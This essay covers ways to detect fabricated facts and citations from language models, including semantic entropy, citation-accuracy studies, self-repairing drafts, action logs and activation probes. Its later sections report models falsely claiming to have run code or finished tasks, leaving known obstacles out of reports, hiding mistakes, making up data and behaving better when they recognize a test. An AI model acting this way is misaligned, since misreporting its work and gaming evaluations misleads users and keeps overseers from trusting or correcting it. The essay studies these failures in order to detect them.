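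The chat formatting in the prompts also contributed to Mistral's confident errors. When the researchers removed it, the errors fell from 1,630 to 864, but the base version had only 63 in the same comparison.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues limit the gap, more strictly when the model starts out uncertain. In a stress test with eight passes over the training data, this reduced confident errors by 35 percent. After a single pass the reduction was only 2.4 percent, so the benefit in ordinary training may be small.

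### How large the blind spot is

Confident answers are the hardest test for a method that looks for disagreement, because a model usually repeats an answer to which it gives a very high probability. In Huang and colleagues' main results, only 5 to 16 percent of the post-trained models' wrong answers were confident. The near-chance scores don't measure how well the method detects the rest.

Tests on all answers give better results. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) tested SINdex, a later variant of semantic entropy, on two Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters. Using ten samples, SINdex had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.81 across four sets of questions. Detectors trained on a model's internal activations scored higher. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy itself fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 after post-training. That drop is hard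 to reconcile with the SINdex results unless the 0.51 also comes from confident answers only.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found an AUROC of 0.638 for self-consistency. Semantic entropy gave correct answers more suspicious scores than wrong ones.

To compare these results with the likelihood ratios for other signs of fabrication, suppose that a detector's scores for true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10 percent of true answers. Real scores do not follow such neat curves, so the last two columns are approximate.

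| Check | What it was tested on | AUROC | False items flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect question | GPT-4's titles | 0.878 | 64% | 6.4 |
| Semantic entropy | six models, all answers | 0.790 | 44% | 4.4 |
| SINdex | two Qwen3 models, all answers | 0.66–0.81 | 24–49% | 2.4–4.9 |
| Final-layer entropy | Qwen3-8B, confident answers | 0.732 | 34% | 3.4 |
| Self-consistency | Mistral-7B, confident answers | 0.535 | 12% | 1.2 |
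| Self-consistency | Qwen3-8B, confident answers | 0.516 | 11% | 1.1 |

Even the best of these ratios is modest. If 2 percent of references were invented, a flag with a ratio of 6.4 would raise the probability that a reference was invented to about 12 percent.

Confident errors are few, but they are the errors users are most likely to believe. Between 11 and 26 percent of the post-trained models' confident answers were wrong. A user who gets the same reply ten times would reasonably feel reassured, but at those rates would often be mistaken.

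### Inventions that build on earlier ones

Checking for contradictions can also miss errors in long texts, because a model writes each sentence as a continuation of everything before it, including its own mistakes. In the invented decision "Miller v. United Airlines", for example, the wrong date for United's bankruptcy was consistent with the invented dates around it. Samples that continue from the same false beginning may all contain the same next false detail.

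Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied whether unsupported claims tend to follow one another in long answers to open-ended prompts. A version of Claude with web search checked each claim and marked those it could not support. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Difficult topics could create the same pattern by producing more errors throughout an answer, but the pattern also held among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

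According to Chakrabarti, the model's uncertainty rises when it starts an invention and halves within one token, because a fluent continuation is easy to predict even when its premise is false. A detector that relies on this uncertainty would therefore catch the first invention more easily than later ones.

To test this, Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy for unsupported claims from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first claims.

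The test does not show how many of the later inventions a detector would miss, because that depends on the semantic entropy of true claims, which the comparison does not include. An invention that scores 0.2 stands out if true claims score close to 0, but not if they also score around 0.2. Chakrabarti does not claim to have compared detectors directly.

The total doesn't show that the number of later inventions per first invention fell with model size, from six in the smallest model to 2.2 in the largest of the four. Larger models start fewer runs of errors and make fewer errors overall, even though each invention raises the risk of another by more than it does in smaller models.

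A checker can avoid part of this problem by asking about each detail in a new session, without the earlier text. But the question must not repeat the false premise. Asking "When did United go bankrupt during the *Miller* case?" can lead the model to continue the story, so the checker should ask only "When did United go bankrupt?"

### The reply that only arbitrary errors count

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, and they said from the start that it does not guarantee factual accuracy. They would therefore not count the stable errors as a failure of their method. They think consistent errors have different causes and so need different remedies.

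This is a fair description of what the method measures, but it is partly true by definition. If only answers that vary count as confabulations, then GPT-4 did not confabulate when it credited Hillier and Lieberman with a nonexistent book. GPT-4's answer, like Claude's chess answer about Michael Batkin, is better described as a consistent confabulation.

Huang and colleagues' comparison makes the narrow definition harder to defend. A base model and its post-trained version may both lack the same fact. If the base model's guesses vary, they count as confabulations under the definition. If post-training makes the model settle on one of those wrong guesses, that answer no longer counts as a confabulation, even though it is no more accurate.

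The distinction between arbitrary and consistent errors doesn't help a reader check a suspicious citation, because the reader must already know the citation is wrong to tell which kind of error it is.

### Questions about peripheral details

If a model repeats the same fabricated answer, a different question might still expose it. Agrawal and colleagues suggested asking for a work's year, venue, or "notable, distinguishing details", but left this for later research. The title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* strongly suggests its authors. It gives much less indication of what the third chapter covers, so answers to that question might vary. Interviewers use the same approach when they ask pairs of suspects who finished eating first.

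However, models often get such details wrong for real works too, including DOIs, so asking for a DOI would produce varying answers whether the paper is real or invented. The year can also legitimately differ between a preprint and its journal version.

Suppose answers about authors vary for 80 percent of invented works and 10 percent of genuine ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If answers about page numbers vary for 98 percent of invented works and 80 percent of genuine ones, asking about page numbers catches more inventions, but the ratio is only about 1.2. The most useful questions are about details that the model has probably learned for real works and cannot guess from the title. Such questions are easier to find for famous books than for obscure articles, which are also harder to check in other ways.

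Rewording the question is another option. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes methods that sample several answers to one question from methods that ask the same question in different words. Rewording may change an answer that depended on the original phrasing, but a strong association like the one between Hillier and his textbook would probably produce the same answer again. True answers can change as well. Ganesh and Shokri found more than 50 percent inconsistency between prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucinations. They also found that connecting a model to a search tool helps overall but can introduce new inconsistencies.

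### Asking a second model

The survey also describes SAC3, a method that rewords the question and also puts it to a second model to find errors that self-consistency checks miss. When one model gives the same fabricated answer every time, another may give a different one. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year for Kalai's dissertation, so comparing their answers would have revealed the problem even if each model had repeated its own answer every time.

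This check works only if the models' errors are independent. Most models learn from much of the same text, so a second model may well connect the invented operations research title with Hillier and Lieberman too. A common misconception would also pass. The models may also disagree about a true but obscure fact because the second one never learned it.

A second model is more useful if it answers the question itself than if it only scores the first model's answer. Manakul and colleagues tried using the probabilities that LLaMA assigned to GPT-3's sentences as a measure of their truth. This worked worse than using GPT-3's own probabilities, and with several other models it was close to guessing. The researchers think this is because models differ in style, so one model may assign a low probability to another's ordinary wording.

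In Chakrabarti's experiments, a larger model scored the words a small model was considering as it wrote. Where the two models diverged sharply, the software made the small model less likely to choose words on which the gap between them was unusually large. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent in six models from three families. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling because the larger model has to run alongside the small one at every step. Anyone who can run the larger model could also ask it the question directly.

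Chakrabarti concludes that detectors need an outside reference, and SelfCheckGPT's tests support this. Manakul and colleagues repeated their experiment after replacing the model's 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score across all sentences barely changed, from 93.4 to 93.6, but it rose from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder task of finding major errors in partly accurate passages.

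Agrawal and colleagues say that checking a publication index would detect invented references more accurately than their questions do. Self-consistency is more useful for claims that no index covers, or for deciding which of many references to look up first. References with consistent answers still have to be looked up, because a model can also answer consistently about a reference it invented.

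## What happens to these signals as models improve

Post-training made self-consistency checks less useful, and wrong details might seem bound to go the same way. A better model would know that Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit, so it would not put him in an invented Eleventh Circuit decision. But the prediction that wrong details will become useless combines three changes:

- Models invent less often. This lowers the base rate, so a larger share of alarms are false even if the check works as well as before.
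- The remaining inventions contain fewer visible errors. This lowers the likelihood ratio, and more inventions pass unnoticed.
- Checkers improve. They catch more inventions or raise fewer false alarms, and either one raises the likelihood ratio.

In the earlier worked example, the first two changes together cut the probability that a flagged item is invented from 55 percent to 7 percent. If the checker also cut its false alarms from 1 percent of genuine items to 0.1 percent, that probability would rise to 43 percent, but the check would still miss 85 percent of the inventions. An alarm can therefore remain useful evidence that an item is invented even when the absence of one is only weak evidence that an item is genuine.

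As models improve, they make fewer visible errors in fabricated content, but also fewer mistakes about real sources. If the share of items with a visible error falls from 60 to 15 percent among fabricated items and from 4 to 1 percent among genuine ones, the likelihood ratio stays at 15. Wrong details become weaker evidence of fabrication only if their rate falls by a larger proportion in fabricated content than in genuine content.

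### How often current models invent

Developers report on their models' factual errors in system cards, the test reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. The difference was largest at settings that leave the model little time to reason.

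OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The selection may also favor the newer model. If Sol made some of the flagged errors, those conversations are in the test because Sol had already failed in them.

According to a company figure in van Weelie (2026), *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave responses with at least one factual error about 68 percent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. OpenAI had tuned the new version to give shorter answers, which may explain part of the drop. For example, if each claim has an independent 2 percent chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 33 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 10 claims has an 18 percent chance.

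Error rates are hard to interpret without abstention rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives both for a set of factual questions in many languages. The model answered 12.1 percent of the questions incorrectly, the lowest rate of the models compared, and answered "unsure" to 55.2 percent, leaving about 33 percent correct. Of the answers it did commit to, which are the ones that end up in documents, about 27 percent were wrong.

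A model can also recall more facts than its rivals and still be worse at declining questions it would get wrong. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only fifteenth on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 32 of the other 40, while a weaker model answers 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 28 of the other 70. The stronger model gives more false answers because it declines only 8 questions, compared with 42 for the weaker model.

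Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, are two of the strongest models of 2026, but the newer one gave more incorrect answers to factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 also gave more correct answers and declined to answer less often. Its net score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, by less than the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model.

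Confident wording is also a weak sign that an answer is correct. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

Developers can train models to recognize what they can't do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), small open models had to decide, before attempting a math or science problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. The researchers first had each model try every problem five times to see which ones it could solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of +1 when a decision matched those results and −1 when it did not.

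On math problems, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 0.51 to 0.80 out of 1 on a score that weights both decisions equally, and it solved problems as well as before. Training the same model only to imitate the correct decisions left it with 13 percent of its original problem-solving ability. Gains on science questions were smaller. Recognizing that one doesn't know an obscure paper's authors may also be a different skill from recognizing a hard equation.

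Models probably fabricate less than they did two years ago, but the rate depends on how willing a developer makes a model to guess, and it can rise from one release to the next. The remaining fabrications are likely to concern obscure subjects, because a better model has learned the well-known facts. Databases have the most gaps on obscure subjects, so a failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication.

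### Errors in references written with search

Most figures on invented references come from models that answered from memory, but researchers now usually work with models that can search the web. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, from April 2026, tested three of these (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were famous, some had hardly any citations, and some were from 2025 and 2026, mostly too recent to be in the models' training data.

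The researchers gave each model a paper's title and first author and asked for a BibTeX entry. They compared nine fields of each entry, including the authors, year and DOI, with publishers' records. A field counted as correct if it matched any citable version of the paper, so the year of the preprint was also accepted.

Of about 23,100 fields, 83.6 percent were correct, 10.1 percent were missing and 6.3 percent were wrong. Only 50.9 percent of entries had every field right. Accuracy depended heavily on how well known and how recent the paper was:

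| Field | All papers | Famous papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The figures for authors overstate accuracy because the BibTeX study checked only the first author's surname, which was already in the question. When every surname had to match, accuracy fell by 11 points to 79.6 percent. Of the entries that failed only this stricter test, a third left out coauthors, and 23 percent, about 70 entries, had mostly wrong names. These 70 or so entries combine a real title with false authors, the most recognizable pattern in invented references.

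More than half of the wrong fields were partly right, most often titles with small formatting differences. Clearly false values appeared in 2.8 percent of all fields, or about one for every four entries. In 1.8 percent of all fields the value had no identifiable source, and in 1.0 percent it came from a different paper or the wrong version.

The study included only real papers, so these figures show how often errors occur without fabrication. Page numbers were wrong or missing in 58.6 percent of the entries for recent papers. Even if every invented reference had this defect, the defect's likelihood ratio as a sign of fabrication would be at most 1.7. For famous papers, 6.8 percent of entries had the defect, which puts the limit at about 15. Both limits would be higher if only wrong page numbers were counted.

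The study also complicates the idea that several errors together point to an invented work. About 65 percent of the flawed entries had one or two bad fields, but the other 477, 17 percent of all entries, had at least three. In 91 percent of the entries with a bad year, the DOI was bad too. A cluster of errors in a model-written reference is better evidence that a model was involved than that the paper doesn't exist.

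The models searched for 97.4 percent of the entries, so failing to search explains few of the errors. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry. The models often had trouble using what they found, particularly for recent papers. The companies' software does not show whether a model copied a page number from a search result or filled it in from memory, so the researchers couldn't determine where the errors arose.

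Stronger models have come out since, and they would probably do better. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4 percent of the fields right for recent papers, compared with 56.9 percent for GPT-5 and 54.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such a large difference between models released within months of one another suggests that much of the problem lies in how each company builds its search tool, which the company can fix.

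### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model that writes from retrieved documents is less likely to invent a source, because it has real ones to cite. It can still misread them, or cite one for a claim that isn't in it. The reference will then have the right authors, year and pages, since the software copied them from a real record.

Legal research tools were among the first commercial products to work this way. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 journal article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. Their definition covered both false statements of law and false claims that a cited source supports a statement, so the figure is not a rate of invented cases and can't be compared directly with the share of invented references in scientific papers. The tools they tested are two years old. The library cites a 2026 appeals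 court decision, *United States v. Farris*, as a more recent sign that such tools still fail.

Looking up a cited source shows only that it exists. As with the false holdings in court filings, someone has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim.

Search makes bibliographic errors less useful as signs of fabrication. Models that search invent fewer sources, and a larger share of their remaining false claims have correct references. When the cited source is real, the likelihood ratio of a wrong page number is probably close to 1, because misrepresenting a source shouldn't make a model much more likely to get the page number wrong.

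Other details can still help. If a sentence cites a 2019 trial for the effects of a drug first made in 2022, the claim conflicts with the date of its source, and a checker can see this without reading the whole article. But there is no such conflict when the cited work is on the right subject and from the right period, as search results usually are.

### When a system repairs its own draft

Some systems now check their drafts before users see them. The BibTeX study tested a version of this with clibib, a tool that looks up papers in publishers' records. After a model wrote an entry, clibib fetched the paper's record and the model revised the entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8 percent of the fields that had been correct.

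Ordinary users will probably see a smaller gain. The researchers had used clibib to build much of their answer key, so a revised entry was likely to match it. They also gave the software the correct link or identifier for each paper, which someone with a bad reference usually doesn't have. In another test, GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves. This approach corrected 49 percent of the missing fields, but only 18 percent of the fields with no identifiable source and 15 percent of the fields taken from elsewhere.

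The study contained no invented papers, but its rules show what could happen to one. The entry stays unchanged if the lookup finds no record. Otherwise, the software passes the record to the model if the two titles share at least 30 percent of their main words. GPT-4's nonexistent *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* shares three of five main words with the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, so it would pass. If the model then identifies the two as the same book, it replaces every field, and the citation of an invented book becomes an accurate reference to a real one. The procedure does not check whether the real book supports the sentence that cites it.

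A system that corrects every detail that fails a check produces text that passes the check, whether or not its main claim is true. Because of this selection effect, a drafting system could have repaired the fabricated "Varghese" decision by replacing Higginbotham with a judge of the Eleventh Circuit and changing the bankruptcy to Chapter 13 throughout. Both changes would have made the decision more convincing even though it did not exist.

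The docket number is harder to repair, because no number is correct for a case that was never filed. The system can only delete the number, keep a false one or drop the case. Details that belong to one particular record should therefore remain useful for detecting fabrication longer than details that only have to fit a general pattern, such as which judges sit on which court. An invented meeting or conversation may have no such record to check, and after a good repair it may contain no detectable errors.

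Replacing the whole source is safer than correcting its details, but the new source may not support the claim. In a hypothetical report with 1,000 references, 20 are invented and nothing supports the sentences that cite them. The system finds 18 of the 20 and replaces each with the closest real paper, but only six of the replacements support their sentence. Checking only whether the references exist would show a 90 percent drop in invented references, from 20 to 2, while the number of unsupported sentences has fallen only 30 percent, from 20 to 14.

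People repair drafts in the same way, as the Delaware lawyer did when he removed the quotation marks from false quotations but kept the statements. Training could have a similar effect on a model. If developers reward answers that pass an automatic check, the model can earn the reward by learning the facts, by abstaining, or by writing claims the check can't test.

If a system has used a check to correct its draft, passing that check again is almost no evidence that the draft is accurate, so a reader learns more from a check the system did not run. For example, if the system matched titles against a database, the reader can open the cited paper and look for the claim.

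The best use of a repair system may be to record what it changed. A reference that needed a new author list and DOI deserves more suspicion than one that was right the first time, but readers can't tell them apart in the finished text.

### Reports of actions that never happened

Models that use tools can also fabricate descriptions of their own work. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had run code on a laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. This is impossible because a language model has no laptop.

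It is also avoidable. If the model had written only that it ran the code and got 0.37, the statement would have been just as false, but no reader could have seen anything wrong with it. Many models really can run code, so an honest report would look the same.

Recent models fabricate such reports less often in tests. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of completed actions, checks or continuing background work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task required a web search but the search tool was broken, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

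These figures are relative, so a fourfold difference could mean 4 percent against 1 percent or 40 percent against 10 percent. OpenAI also ran the tests without the standard instructions its own products use to discourage this behavior. Anthropic similarly found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its previous models to falsely claim it had finished a task.

Fabrication remains a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. These models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when they reported their work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such an obstacle might be a missing file.

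Omission is the extreme case of fabrication without errors. A report that leaves out problems can lead readers to believe the work went smoothly, even though every detail in it is correct.

Mowshowitz doubts that stable test scores are good news, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, its rate of false reports could be higher in ordinary use than in published tests.

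An action log is much better evidence of whether a model did what it reports than the wording of the report. When a model runs a program or searches the web, it sends a request to other software, which carries it out and can record the request, the time and the result. If the log is complete and contains no such request, the model did not run the program or do the search, even if its report is fluent and free of errors.

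The log works like the printed case reporters that exposed "Varghese", since an entry missing from a complete record suggests fabrication. A matching entry is also evidence that the action was real. Suppose the log lacks a matching entry for 99 percent of fabricated actions and, because of occasional recording faults, for 1 percent of real ones. A missing entry then has a likelihood ratio of 99 in favor of fabrication, and a matching entry divides the odds of fabrication by 99. A wrong detail in the report might raise those odds just as much, but the absence of wrong details would barely lower them.

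Readers can also use a log to find omissions. If the model tried to open a file and received an error, the log contains the error even if the final message leaves it out.

A log entry can show that a model ran a test program, but a person still has to find out whether the program tested the right thing. The BibTeX study found that a record of a search does not show that the model used the results. The log must also cover every tool the model can reach and come from software that the model can't edit.

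A model generates its written reasoning in the same way as its answer, so the reasoning is not a log of its actions, even when both appear on the same screen. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Written reasoning may therefore become less useful for catching false reports as models improve, but a separate record of tool use does not depend on what the model includes in its reasoning.

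Many users never see a log. Someone who receives a finished report by email has only the model's description of its work, and to check that description would have to ask the sender for the log or repeat the work.

### Detectors that read internal activity

A model's internal computations may also contain signs of invention that don't appear in the text. As a model writes, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some activations corresponded to whether the model treated a name as familiar. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize such patterns. To train one, researchers collect answers in which they know which details are false, record the activations at both true and false details, and fit a formula that separates the two groups.

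In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to label invented names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes to flag them token by token. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

If scores follow the same idealized bell curves as in the earlier comparison of self-consistency methods, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 that wrongly flags 10 percent of true details would catch about 70 percent of the false ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 7, compared with about 3 for semantic entropy. But if only 2 percent of details are false, just one flag in eight would be correct.

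Probes have an advantage as models improve because they don't depend on a mistake in the text. An invented page number can be plausible while the model's activations still differ from those it has when it recalls a real one. A probe also measures activations as the model writes, before any errors are corrected, and it doesn't require generating ten more answers for comparison.

It is less likely to help with learned misconceptions, which the model has absorbed from its training data much as it absorbs facts, or with real sources that the model has misread. A formula fitted to one model's activations may not work on the next, so developers have to test it again with each release.

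Training a model sometimes makes better use of the information it contains than a probe does. Yang and colleagues fitted a probe to predict from the question alone whether a small Qwen3 model could solve a math problem. The probe scored 0.70 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Models they trained to make this prediction themselves scored 0.84 and 0.85. But a probe leaves the model unchanged, so it can't reduce the model's ability to solve problems.

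The main obstacle for readers is that only someone who runs the model can read its activations. The company behind a chatbot could use a probe to mark doubtful dates as the answer appears, but an editor or judge who receives the finished document cannot.

Even companies with access to a model's internals don't rely solely on analyzing them. To assess Mythos 5.1, Anthropic analyzed the model's internals, ran behavioral tests, and monitored its use inside the company.
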